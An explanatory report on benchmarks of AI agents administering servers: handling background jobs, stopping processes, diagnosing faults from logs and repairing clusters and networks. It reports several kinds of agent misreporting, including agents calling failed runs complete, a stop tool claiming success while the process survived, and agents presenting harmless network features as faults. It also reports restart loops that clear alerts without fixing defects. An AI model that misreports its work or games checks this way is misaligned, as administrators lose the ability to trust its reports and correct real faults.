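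In a benchmark built from these faults, mostly on Windows and with older models, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as complete. An agent is unlikely to find this kind of error by rereading its command, because the command was correct.

### Background jobs

Long jobs such as backups often run in the background so that the agent can do other things. The agent then has to check separately whether the job finished.

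The *RECEIPT* study tested this with a small program that recorded its start and end and regularly logged that it was still running. In Claude Code, a background job started by the main agent ran to the end, and the harness reported that it had finished. But if a sub-agent (a second agent that the main one starts for part of the work) used the same background option, the harness killed the job when the sub-agent returned, 2 to 6 seconds into a 150-second run, without reporting it. Jobs that the sub-agent started with the shell's `nohup` or `&` kept running.

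In Codex CLI, the harness killed an ordinary 100-second foreground command after 10 to 14 seconds, but the agent said it was still running. Three background jobs outlived the session and finished. The agent called the state of one "unknown" and said the other two were still running. The researchers ran these tests on Windows, so the details may not carry over to a Linux server.

An administrator can avoid most of this by having the agent start long jobs with `systemd-run`. The job then runs under systemd instead of the harness, and the system log records how it ended.

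### Stopping the right process

Stopping a job has similar problems. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested the built-in tools of three harnesses in Linux containers, five times each. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex stopped the right process by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Five runs is a small sample, and the results apply only to the versions tested.

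A harness often starts a small shell, which then starts the real program, and the task number may refer only to the shell. After Claude Code's stop command, the real program kept running as a child of process 1. In the nginx example, Apache also ran under process 1, which was one reason to think it was a regular service. An agent that later finds the leftover program could draw the same conclusion and leave it running, even though it is holding a port or writing to a file. Li and colleagues argue that a stop command should end a process and everything it started, and that the harness should check that this happened.

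No published test seems to measure how often agents stop the wrong process. An agent could do so by running `pkill -f node` to stop a test copy of a Node.js website it had started. The command stops every process whose command line contains "node", if the agent's account has permission, and that may include the live website. It returns 0 if any process matched, so the agent can't tell from the exit status whether it stopped the live website.

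Choosing the newest process isn't reliable either. Li and colleagues got a false result that way in their experiments because the agent's own commands were newer than the target process. They recommend searching for a distinctive marker in the command line. For a service, using its name is safer still, as in `systemctl stop website-test`, because systemd tracks which processes belong to it.

### Several jobs on one machine

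A server usually has more than one job in progress. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AOS-Bench to test whether an agent can manage a series of tasks that share a machine. They took command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, TerminalWorld and other sources, and gave the agent a container with four processor cores and 8 GiB of memory. In the medium workloads, 10 tasks arrived over 20 minutes, and in the heavy ones, 20 arrived over an hour. The agent decided when to start each task and could give it to a sub-agent. For comparison, each system also did the same tasks one at a time, each in its own container.

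| Model | Medium, separately | Medium, shared | Heavy, separately | Heavy, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5% | 79.7% | 75.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 85.3% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 74.3% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 46.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.9% | 53.9% | 60.1% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% | 54.4% | 58.1% | 35.4% |

The scores include partial credit. Every system did worse on the shared machine, and on the medium workloads the size of the drop was only weakly related to how well the system did on single tasks. GLM and Kimi scored almost the same when they worked on tasks separately, but 14 points apart on the shared machine.

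Much of the loss came from tasks that an agent never started. In the heavy workloads, Opus started every task, while DeepSeek never started 48% of them and GLM 25%. GLM was also inconsistent. On one workload it started all 20 tasks in one attempt and 8 in each of the other two. A fixed rule of running two tasks at a time, with no judgement by the agent, came within four points of GLM's best result. An administrator could therefore let an ordinary job queue decide how many tasks run at once.

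Zhu and colleagues also found false reports of success when they compared four ways of scheduling GLM's work. Depending on the method, between 9.4% and 23.2% of the tasks GLM reported as complete failed the final check. Some of these reports may have been true when the agent made them. Five of the medium workloads contained two tasks that had to write their answers to the same file, so finishing one destroyed the result of the other. That was a mistake in the benchmark, but two jobs on a real server can conflict in the same way, and a check made when the first one finishes would not catch it.

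AOS-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can inspect or stop a particular process, and its tasks have no deadlines or priorities. It also recorded the memory limit without enforcing it. Kimi exceeded the limit in 40% of its heavy runs and Opus in 20%. Both lost credit for the tasks they completed afterwards, but their programs usually kept running. When a server runs out of memory, the kernel kills a process to free some, and it may kill the database instead of the agent's job.

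## Can agents find the cause of an error from logs?

Agents can usually tell from a log roughly what went wrong, but they often fail to name the root cause when a system has many connected parts. On one benchmark of cluster failures, the best model averages 56%. On a harder one, the best model found every cause in only a quarter of incidents. Agents also report faults that don't exist, especially when the request for help is vague. Most of this evidence comes from clusters and networks, and there is little on ordinary Linux logs.

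### One failure, three tasks

Suppose a web shop starts showing an error page during the night. This invented example brings together four lines from different logs, where they would be among thousands of others:

```
02:10:04 systemd: Started report.service
02:14:31 kernel: Out of memory: Killed process 2317 (node)
02:14:31 systemd: shop.service: Main process exited, code=killed, status=9/KILL
02:14:33 nginx: [error] connect() failed (111: Connection refused) while connecting to upstream
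```

Explaining an error message is the easiest task. If someone pastes the last line of the log into a chat window, the model only has to know that nginx passes requests to another program, the "upstream", and that the error means this program isn't accepting connections.

Finding the relevant lines is harder because the agent has to search a long log without knowing which words to look for. A search for "error" would find only the nginx line.

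Finding the root cause is harder still. Nginx failed because the shop program had stopped. The kernel had killed that program because the server ran out of memory. The report job that started four minutes earlier probably used up the memory, although these lines don't prove it. An agent that restarts the shop program gets the site working again, but the site will probably fail the next time the report runs.

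### Explaining an error message

Masri, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Small Language Models and Small Reasoning Language Models*, describe real Linux system logs as understudied compared with other kinds of logs. They collected journal entries from six production servers and had nine small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, rate the severity of 9,355 of the entries from 0 (emergency) to 7 (debugging detail).

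| What the model received | Best model | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The entry alone | Qwen3-1.7B | 33.6% |
| The entry and five fixed examples | Qwen3-4B | 56.0% |
| The entry and the five most similar rated entries | Qwen3-4B | 95.6% |

Given only the log entry, six of the nine models scored below the roughly 21% they would have gotten by always answering "informational". Some of the errors were in formatting. For example, one model often added an explanation when the instructions required a single digit.

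The rise to 95.6% probably came more from copying than from understanding. The similar entries came from the same servers, and a program tends to give the same kind of message the same severity each time, so a model could often copy the rating. Even so, Qwen3-1.7B scored lower with the similar entries (29.0%) than with the fixed examples (43.3%).

Rating severity is also a different task from explaining an error. Programmers choose the levels without a strict standard. In the shop example, systemd would record the start of the report job as informational. That is the most useful line, but an agent that runs `journalctl -p err`, which hides everything less serious than an error, would never see it.

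In *LogRouter*, Coskuner, Zeybel and Dolan (2026) tested a system that answers questions about logs, a task closer to explaining an error. The system runs at a Turkish research institute and uses Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It averaged 0.83 out of 1 on Linux logs, but on only 19 questions. One of the models that wrote the answers also graded them, and it gave higher scores to long answers in the style of the reference than to short, exact ones.

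Other scores measure how similar an answer's wording is to a reference answer. In *LLMLogAnalyzer* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.61 on such a measure for its answers about a Linux log. This kind of measure can give a high score to "the disk is not full" when the correct answer is "the disk is full".

Today's leading models probably explain common log messages well, since manuals and forum threads discuss many of them. These studies tested much weaker models, so they provide little evidence about how well today's models do this.

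### Finding the relevant lines

Coskuner and colleagues also compared ways of searching logs. Their standard method splits a log into 25-line pieces and retrieves the ten closest in meaning to the question. On average, across four kinds of log, it found 15% of the relevant pieces, while a keyword search found 36%. Both figures may be too low, because they were measured by searching the retrieved pieces for the text of the reference answer, which may paraphrase the log.

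An agent with a shell can already search logs for keywords with `grep` and try other words if it finds nothing. It should also use a program to count log entries. In early versions of Coskuner and colleagues' system, a language model answered questions such as how many errors had occurred and gave wrong totals, so the system now sends those questions to a database. On a single server, an agent can count matching lines with `grep -c`.

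A larger test comes from the monitoring company Dynatrace. Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026), in *SLS-Bench*, used a language model to turn 90 public reports of real outages into artificial logs with about 56,000 entries each. An agent analysed each log with Python and wrote a summary of the incident, including a timeline, the root cause and the evidence. Two other models compared the summary with a reference. A score of 0.75 means a good match, which the researchers treat as the threshold for a reliable account. These are four of the results:

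| Model | Score | Cost per log | Time per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 0.73 | $1.56 | 6.9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high effort) | 0.61 | $1.91 | 9.9 min |
| GLM-5 | 0.49 | $0.59 | 7.9 min |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.27 | $0.25 | 11.8 min |

The best models nearly reached the maximum score for the overall diagnosis. They lost more points on the timeline and on supporting their claims with evidence, where scores levelled off at 0.7 to 0.8. The main problem in GPT-5.4's worst-supported summaries was that they left out or misread the most important log entries. An agent can therefore identify the right cause without supporting it correctly, so before acting on a diagnosis, an administrator should ask for the exact log lines with their timestamps and check them against the log.

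The test is easier than a real search in some ways. Each log covers only the parts of the system needed to show how the failure happened, whereas a real server also records a lot of unrelated activity. Every log also contains a failure, so the agent never has to decide whether there was one.

GPT-5.2 generated the logs and was also one of the judges, which might have favoured OpenAI's models. The other judge, an Anthropic model, ranked the models almost identically, so such a bias probably doesn't explain the ranking. All of these models are older than today's leading models.

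### Evidence outside the logs

An agent can search the logs perfectly and still not find the cause of an error. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (Cai, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers caused 400 faults in a demonstration web shop running on eight virtual machines. Experts labelled the evidence that an agent should use to diagnose each fault.

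Logs were part of the evidence for only 56.2% of the faults, partly because a program can fail before it writes an error message. Metrics, which are measurements over time such as memory use, were part of the evidence for 92.8%. At least two kinds of evidence were needed for 62.5% of the faults.

The researchers chose the mix of faults, and many were overloads, which show up in metrics. Diagnosing configuration errors might depend more on logs. But 82 of the faults used up a whole machine's processor, memory or disk, which can happen on any server. In the shop example, a record of memory use would show whether it started to climb when the report job began.

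Agents can also overlook a log that does contain evidence. For a disk fault in SREGym, another benchmark, no agent read the kernel log.

### Naming the root cause

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests agents on 59 incidents in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines. Each agent gets shell access to files saved during the incident, including logs, alerts, metrics and a map of how the services depend on each other. It has up to 100 turns to list the parts of the system that caused the failure. Every model uses the same harness and attempts each incident three times.

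In one incident, users could not reach the shop's frontend, the service that delivers its web pages. The alerts showed when the problem began, and the logs and request records pointed to the frontend. The agent then found the cause in the configuration files, a network policy that blocked all of the frontend's ports.

An agent that misses any true cause scores 0. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct. The table applies this rule to the frontend incident, with an invented second cause in the last two rows.

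| True causes | Agent's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Network policy | Network policy | 1 |
| Network policy | Network policy, frontend | 0.5 |
| Network policy | Frontend | 0 |
| Network policy, full disk | Network policy | 0 |
| Network policy, full disk | Network policy, full disk, frontend | 0.67 |

When the benchmark came out in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Naming wrong causes lowers the score, so these figures are not the share of incidents solved. If every incident had one cause, an agent that always found it but also named a wrong one would score 50%, the same as an agent that gave a perfect answer half the time and missed the cause the other half. An administrator would much prefer the first agent, because checking two possible causes is easier than starting the diagnosis again.

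Newer models do better. In Artificial Analysis' undated *ITBench-AA Benchmark* ranking, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%.

*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the original version of the benchmark, reported that agents resolved 13.8% of comparable incidents in February 2025. The rise since then overstates the progress, because the earlier test used running systems and a different scoring method.

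### Why longer investigations did not score better

In the May results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per incident and scored 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Gemma 4, a much cheaper open model, averaged 58 turns and scored 37%.

Artificial Analysis and IBM attribute this to models that investigate too much and list too many causes. Some list symptoms that appeared at the same time as the fault. Others list the tool that the testers used to create the fault, such as the controller of Chaos Mesh, a program for causing failures on purpose. Either addition lowers the score even when the list also includes the true cause.

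Naming the testers' tool is a defensible answer, since the tool did cause the fault. The equivalent on a real server might be a scheduled script that keeps overwriting a configuration file. An administrator would want to know about that script, because the fault would come back if the script kept running.

The comparison also doesn't show that stopping earlier would help any particular model, because the models differ in many ways besides the number of turns they take. In SLS-Bench, scores rose when Iakovlev and colleagues let each model make more tool calls. GPT-6 Astra takes the fewest turns in the newer ITBench-AA ranking, 12.9 on average, but is not among the top three. A long investigation helps if the agent uses it to rule out possible causes, but it does harm if the agent only adds more.

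### Starting from a user's complaint

ITBench-AA gives the agent files that already cover the right incident. Someone responding to a real failure may have only a user's complaint and days of data to search. Gong, Choi and colleagues tried to reproduce this situation in *ORCA-Bench*, using a demonstration web shop made of 19 services. The shop ran for six days and produced more than 50 GB of monitoring data. The agents had the shop's source code and could search the data with the same tools engineers use.

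The benchmark has 1,079 tasks. Some begin with a precise report about a failing service, and others with only a vague one, such as "users are reporting site issues". Failures may be minutes or many hours old, and several can overlap.

According to a summary by Traversal, the company behind the benchmark, the best of five leading models found every root cause in 25.3% of medium-difficulty incidents. On the hardest tasks, where the models were given only a vague report, the best result was 10%. Removing the source code lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40% of investigations.

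Traversal, which developed the benchmark with Columbia University and Cornell Tech, sells agents for this kind of work. The summary's claim that better general models won't be enough without specialised data systems is also an argument for buying Traversal's product. This conflict of interest is a reason to wait for independent results before relying on the exact figures. Still, expert engineers checked the answers, and the company says the automated scoring agreed almost perfectly with human judges.

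ORCA-Bench's 25.3% and ITBench-AA's 56.2% are not directly comparable because the tasks, models and scoring differ, and ORCA-Bench gives no partial credit in its main figure. The drop with vague reports suggests that administrators can easily improve results by writing more specific reports. For example, "The checkout page has returned an error since about 02:15" gives the agent a service, a symptom and a time to search. If the failing program was written in-house, access to its source code will probably help too.

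### Symptoms mistaken for causes

Gong and colleagues found that models often named the most visible symptom instead of tracing the failure to its cause. This matters most when the failing service depends on a second service, which depends on a third, and the fault is in the third.

*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an ITBench-AA incident in which someone took servers offline for maintenance and set off seven alerts about high error rates. An agent that goes through the alerts one by one can collect plenty of evidence of errors without checking what changed before they began.

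The same thing can happen with the four log lines from the web shop. If the agent stops at the nginx error, it will restart nginx, which changes nothing. If it stops at the dead shop program, it will restart that and report success, and a quick check of the website will show it working. If it stops at the memory shortage, it may recommend a bigger server. Each explanation is true but incomplete, and the agent can quote a real log line to support it.

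To get further, the agent has to ask why each event happened and check the answer. When Linux kills a process for lack of memory, the kernel normally logs a table of how much memory each process was using. This would show whether the report job was responsible. If the job was using very little, the agent should drop that explanation, even though the timing fits.

### Faults that do not exist

People also report problems that have already gone away or never existed. ORCA-Bench includes tasks with no fault, but Traversal's summary gives no separate result for them. The best evidence comes from *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026), which has 200 scenarios on eight simulated networks of 4 to 32 devices. The devices are Linux containers running real networking software.

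Each scenario begins with a support ticket. In 80 of them, the ticket correctly describes a real fault. In 48, the fault is real but the ticket names the wrong device or cause. In the other 72, the ticket reports a problem but the network is healthy.

Three agents each attempted every scenario three times. Two of them, Claude Code and SADE, use the same Claude model, and SADE adds written procedures for different kinds of fault. The third, ReAct, is a simple loop around GPT-5.

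The agents' scores changed little when a ticket about a real fault was wrong. They averaged 0.93 out of 1 with accurate tickets, 0.96 when the ticket named the wrong device, and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. The agents could directly see evidence of faults such as a stopped service or a missing route, so they dropped the ticket's explanation.

The agents did worse when nothing was wrong. The researchers also rewrote the tickets about healthy networks in different styles. The table shows how often the agents reported a fault, excluding runs that ended without a diagnosis.

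| Style of the ticket | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| Non-technical, certain of a cause | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Non-technical, gives no cause | 32% | 20% | 39% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 28% | 51% | 32% |
| Unsure, with no addresses or device names | 34% | 74% | 45% |

With the least specific tickets, Claude Code also ran out of turns in 49% of runs. Together, the two figures mean that it correctly said the network was healthy in only about 13% of all runs.

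The records of the agents' work show that they often correctly disproved the reported symptom, but then kept looking until they found a harmless feature of the network to present as the cause. SADE raised the most false alarms with the original technical tickets, and Tseng and colleagues think its extra procedures gave it more ways to find something suspicious. Several of these researchers also developed SADE, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

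Agents can handle a confident but false claim more easily than a vague one. If a user wrongly reports in a ticket that the router at a certain address has failed, the agent can test that router and rule it out, whereas a report that "the internet keeps hiccuping" gives it nothing definite to test.

The correct answer is less obvious in some of these scenarios than the scoring implies. In one ticket, a connection drops "for a few seconds at random", so a successful test now doesn't prove that it was working an hour ago. On a real server, the agent's best answer would often be that it found no fault and that someone should monitor the connection. The researchers also wrote the tickets, so the percentages don't measure how often agents raise false alarms in normal work.

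An administrator can reduce the risk by saying in the request that there may be no fault. They can also ask the agent how its proposed cause would produce the reported symptom. If a user says the website was slow at noon, an old warning about a printer service doesn't explain the slowdown, even if it's the only warning in the log.

### From clusters to one server

The scores from clusters probably understate how well agents diagnose simple faults on a single server. A single server runs fewer programs, the chains of dependencies are shorter, and most of the evidence is on one machine. On a live server, an agent can also test its ideas, which it can't do with the saved files in ITBench-AA. For example, an agent that suspects the shop program is down can send a request directly to the program's port.

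FaulT-Bench is the closest of these tests to ordinary server work, even though it is about networks. Its faults include a stopped name service and a computer with the wrong network mask, which an agent can find with commands such as `systemctl status` and `ip addr`. The high scores on its real faults suggest that agents usually find a simple fault that is still present and directly visible. They are weaker evidence that agents can find the cause of a failure that is already over.

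Those failures may be harder to diagnose on a single server than on a cluster. The benchmark clusters record metrics continuously, but many small servers keep no history of memory or processor use unless someone has installed a tool such as `sar`. Some also keep the system journal only in memory, so an agent that restarts the server to fix a problem deletes the log entries that could have shown the cause.

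## Do the repairs that agents make work?

The better agents repair about half to three-quarters of the faults that appear on a live test cluster. Some of these repairs follow a wrong diagnosis, and others hide the defect or break something else. When faults keep arriving and overlap, agents repair almost none of them in time.

### Separate checks for diagnosis and repair

Most benchmarks in this field check either an agent's diagnosis of a failure or its attempt to fix it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) checks both in the same run. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.

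The benchmark has 90 problems. Each one starts a demonstration application, such as a hotel booking site, on a Kubernetes cluster, with simulated users. The test program then injects a fault, such as a wrong port number or a missing setting. The agent can read logs and metrics and run commands that change the cluster. It has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis, repair the system and report that it has finished. It never learns whether its diagnosis was right.

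A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. The model agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program checks the repair by testing whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy again.

The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex and Stratus. Stratus is an agent for this kind of work, and several of the researchers had helped build it. Each agent attempted every problem three times, so each row in the table covers 270 runs.

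| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Working repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

In a second set of runs with unrelated disturbances, the lowest diagnosis rate was 38.1%. All three models are out of date, so today's best agents would probably do better. The diagnosis rates are well above the top ITBench-AA score in the same month, 47%, partly because Artificial Analysis penalises diagnoses that name extra causes.

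The averages also depend on the mix of faults. Of the 90 problems, 34 come from older benchmarks and 43 resemble them. The other 13 involve faults in hardware or the operating system, or several conditions that interact. On those 13, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 28.2% of runs, Stratus with Sonnet in 17.9% and Codex in 15.4%.

### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

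Claude Code repaired more faults than it correctly diagnosed. Clark and colleagues report how often its repairs worked after a right and after a wrong diagnosis, which makes it possible to break down the total:

| Diagnosis | Share of runs | Repair worked in | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.6% | 83.6% of these | 60.7% |
| Wrong | 27.4% | 54.1% of these | 14.8% |

Claude Code diagnosed the fault correctly in 72.6% of cases and made a working repair in 83.6% of those. It also made a working repair in 54.1% of the cases it misdiagnosed. Together, these rates give an overall repair rate of about 75.5%, which matches the measured 75.6% apart from rounding. About 15 of those 76 percentage points come from repairs made after a wrong diagnosis. For Stratus with Sonnet, the figure is about 24 of 79. On the 13 hardest problems, most of Claude Code's working repairs followed a wrong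 diagnosis.

An agent can fix a fault without first diagnosing it correctly in two ways. It may recognise a symptom and apply a fix that often goes with it, without knowing the cause. Or it may try a repair, see that the failure is still there, and form a new theory. Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one.

The second way is ordinary troubleshooting. The agent may well know the cause by the end, but the benchmark only grades the diagnosis it submitted before the repair. An agent also fails the diagnosis check if it names the right component and fault but gets all three questions about the effects wrong, which scores six out of nine. So the 15 points overstate how often Claude Code fixed something it didn't understand. The study doesn't count the two kinds of repair separately.

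A repair that passes the check can still be a problem if the agent can't explain why it worked. Suppose a website can't reach its database because a configuration file contains the wrong port. The agent suspects the network, changes several settings and happens to correct the port. The website works, but the agent can't tell which change mattered. If a management tool rewrites that file every night from a template with the wrong port, the website will break again. An agent that knew the cause could have looked for where the wrong port came from.

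Knowing the cause of a fault seems to help agents repair it. In every configuration, repairs succeeded less often after a wrong diagnosis than after a correct one, by 25 to 46 percentage points. Some of this gap probably exists because faults that are hard to diagnose are also hard to repair. Even after a correct diagnosis, 11% to 32% of repairs failed.

### How a restart hides a defect

A restart is the most familiar fix that works without a diagnosis. It gives a program fresh memory and new connections and clears any backlog of requests. If an alert fires when the program stops answering, a restart will usually end the alert. In this invented example, a program leaks memory, which means that it keeps taking more without giving any back:

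| Time | Event | Memory used by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Agent restarts the program, and the alert ends | 0.4 GB |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Website works | 2.1 GB |
| Wednesday 09:00 | Website works | 3.8 GB |
| Wednesday 10:40 | Kernel kills the program, and the alert returns | – |

If the agent checks the website on Monday at 09:05, it will find that the repair worked. Any benchmark that checks only then will also score the repair as successful.

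According to Clark and colleagues, a script that only restarts containers in a loop can "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in the original ITBench, because it clears the alerts. SREGym checks the state of the system instead of the alerts, which makes this trick less effective. Even so, `kubectl rollout`, which restarts a service on Kubernetes, made up 29% to 40% of the changes by Claude Code and Codex in the team's tests.

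Restarting is sometimes part of the right repair, though. In one SREGym problem, the services behind a hotel booking site time out if they can't connect to each other within 50 milliseconds, and they retry up to 30 times. A brief processor overload makes connections time out, and the retries then keep the site overloaded after the cause has passed. Correcting the retry setting does not clear the requests already piled up, so someone also has to restart the services. Restarting alone would work only until the next brief overload.

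Agents repaired some failures of this kind by correcting the setting and restarting the services. But each of these failures has two causes, a bad setting and a limit on processor or memory that leaves the system without the spare capacity to recover. No agent identified both. The limit produces no error messages, so an agent can find it only by reading the configuration.

An administrator who lets an agent restart services should ask it to explain why the program failed, and to monitor the program for as long as the failure took to develop. For the leaking program, that means watching its memory use for two days.

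### The disk that no agent suspected

One of SREGym's hardware problems simulates a failing disk. File reads on one machine sometimes return an error, and the MongoDB databases on that machine crash with the message "read: input/output error".

Claude Code, Codex and Stratus each tried this problem three times without added disturbances. None of the nine diagnoses scored above 0.22 out of 1, and none earned any points for describing the fault. The agents blamed a caching program for dropping its connections, the users for sending too many requests, or the application for handling the error badly. None proposed reading the kernel log with `dmesg` or checking the disk's health data with `smartctl`.

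The disk fault was simulated, so the disk's health data would presumably have looked normal. But an agent that suspected the hardware would still have said so in its diagnosis. Experienced administrators normally suspect the disk when a read fails with "Input/output error".

The mistake matters more on a single server than on a cluster. Restarting or reinstalling the database does not fix a failing disk, and it may use up the time left to copy the data. If an agent blames the application for a read error, the administrator should run both commands before allowing any repair.

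### Stopping at the first suspicious thing

A real server always has some minor fault, so Clark and colleagues repeated every test with harmless disturbances, such as a container that crashes and recovers or a few lost network packets. Every five minutes, the test program started two of these at random, each lasting two minutes.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis, undisturbed | Diagnosis, disturbed | Repair, undisturbed | Repair, disturbed |
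|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Three of the four agents scored about ten points lower on diagnosis, but only Stratus with Sonnet got much worse at repair. It often ran out of time, and its average number of repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis fell from 3.8 to 1.6. The others probably did not get much worse at repair because a disturbance goes away on its own while the real fault stays, so an agent that checks its work finds that the repair isn't finished.

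The records show that agents take the first plausible problem they find as the cause and stop considering other explanations. They don't rush into changes, though. On average, they ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change.

In one problem, the web shop's frontend was missing a setting. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the frontend in any run. Stratus raised a low memory limit on another service, while Claude Code concentrated on the program that records requests. In another problem, the database had the wrong password, so a service that depended on it kept crashing. Agents often blamed a memory shortage, although they had seen that the network connection to the database worked and only the login failed. One agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password but still concluded that memory was the cause.

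An administrator can counter this by asking the agent for two or three possible causes, with evidence against each. Telling the agent about known oddities, such as a nightly backup that slows the server, also helps.

### Undoing a failed attempt

When an agent fixes the wrong thing, its changes stay on the server. After three failed attempts, the server still has its original fault, plus three changed settings, any of which might cause new symptoms. Stratus undoes a failed repair before it tries the next one.

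Clark and colleagues credit undoing failed attempts with Stratus' repair rate of 78.5%, the highest in the study. This is plausible because Claude Code used the same model and diagnosed more faults but repaired slightly fewer. But the repair rates differ by only three points, and the researchers didn't test Stratus without this method. In tests with disturbances, Stratus fell 15 points behind Claude Code. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the method raises the success rate.

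A better reason to undo failed repairs is that it leaves the server in a known state when the agent gives up. Kubernetes makes this fairly easy because it keeps earlier versions of a service's configuration. On an ordinary server, the agent has to save a copy of each file before changing it, and some actions can't be undone.

### Many faults at once

In SREGym, the agent starts with a failure that someone has, in effect, already noticed. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an agent looks after a system continuously. About 60 faults arrive over an hour, at an increasing rate, and around six are active at any time. The agent gets no incident reports, only a growing list of alerts. The harness starts the agent every two minutes, gives it just under two minutes to work, and keeps its notes for the next round.

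Each fault is worth up to one point. The agent earns a third for linking an alert to the fault, another third for then naming the right service and cause, and the last for repairing it. The final score is the average, scaled to 100. The researchers ran ten methods, nine of them with two inexpensive models each. These are five of the results:

| Method | Model | Linked to alerts | Cause located | Repaired | Score |
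|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

Runbook looks up each alert in a fixed table and runs the action listed there, such as a restart or a return to the previous version, without using a language model. It had the second-highest score and the highest repair rate. Keep-agent, which had the highest score, also relies on fixed rules to group the alerts and calls a model once per round to choose a cause and a repair. In this test, methods that gave the model more freedom tended to do worse.

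The repair rates are very low, partly because of how the test was designed. The test program removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and a repair counted only if the agent finished it before then. In SREGym, Claude Code needed almost twelve minutes on average to repair a fault, so even a good agent would miss many of these deadlines.

Tian and colleagues also ran shorter tests in which the faults stayed until the end. A simple agent with Kimi K2.5 repaired half of the faults in tests with five and 18% in tests with ten, compared with 0.6% in the long runs. The short tests also differed from the long runs in other ways, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the number of faults.

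Besides running short of time, agents often chose the right service but the wrong remedy. In the long runs, 44 of that simple agent's 46 actions targeted faults it never repaired. One service was failing because someone had deployed it with a bad version label, and the remedy was to return to the previous version. Claude Code identified the service but first tried two configuration changes and a patch that the harness rejected. By the time it returned to the previous version, the fault had only two minutes left, too little for the repair to take effect. Keep-agent faced the same type of fault in another application and went straight to the right remedy, about three minutes after the fault appeared.

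In this benchmark, an agent gets no credit for a repair if the service recovers after a restart but fails again while the fault is still active.

In 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, users saw more errors and delays with the agent than in a run in which nobody did anything. However, the measurement appears to be noisy. One method made only five changes in three runs and still came out 24% worse than doing nothing, while another made no changes and came out 7% better. Differences smaller than these are weak evidence of whether an agent helped.

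A small server rarely has six faults at once, so the results are more relevant to someone who plans to leave an agent in charge of many machines overnight. The Runbook result suggests that a simple script, which costs nothing to run, may do as well as an agent on frequent failures with a known fix.

### Repairs that break something else

A repair can fix the reported problem but cause a new one. In the nginx example, starting one web server took another's sites offline. To count such side effects, you need a list of everything that is supposed to work. Computer networks are well suited to counting them because software can calculate from the configuration files where all traffic will go.

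Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, used this method to test nine models on 231 broken network configurations. Each model received the configuration files, a map of the network and a list of the requirements that were no longer met, such as that one router can reach a certain range of addresses. The model had to propose changes. The test program then simulated the changed network and checked all the requirements, including those that were met before the repair.

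The two main scores, the fix score and the regression rate, are both divided by the number of requirements broken at the start plus any that the model newly broke. Suppose a fault breaks 10 requirements, and a model restores 7 of them but breaks 2 others. Its fix score is 7/12, or 58%, and its regression rate is 2/12, or 17%. A repair is fully correct only if it restores every broken requirement without breaking any others.

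| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

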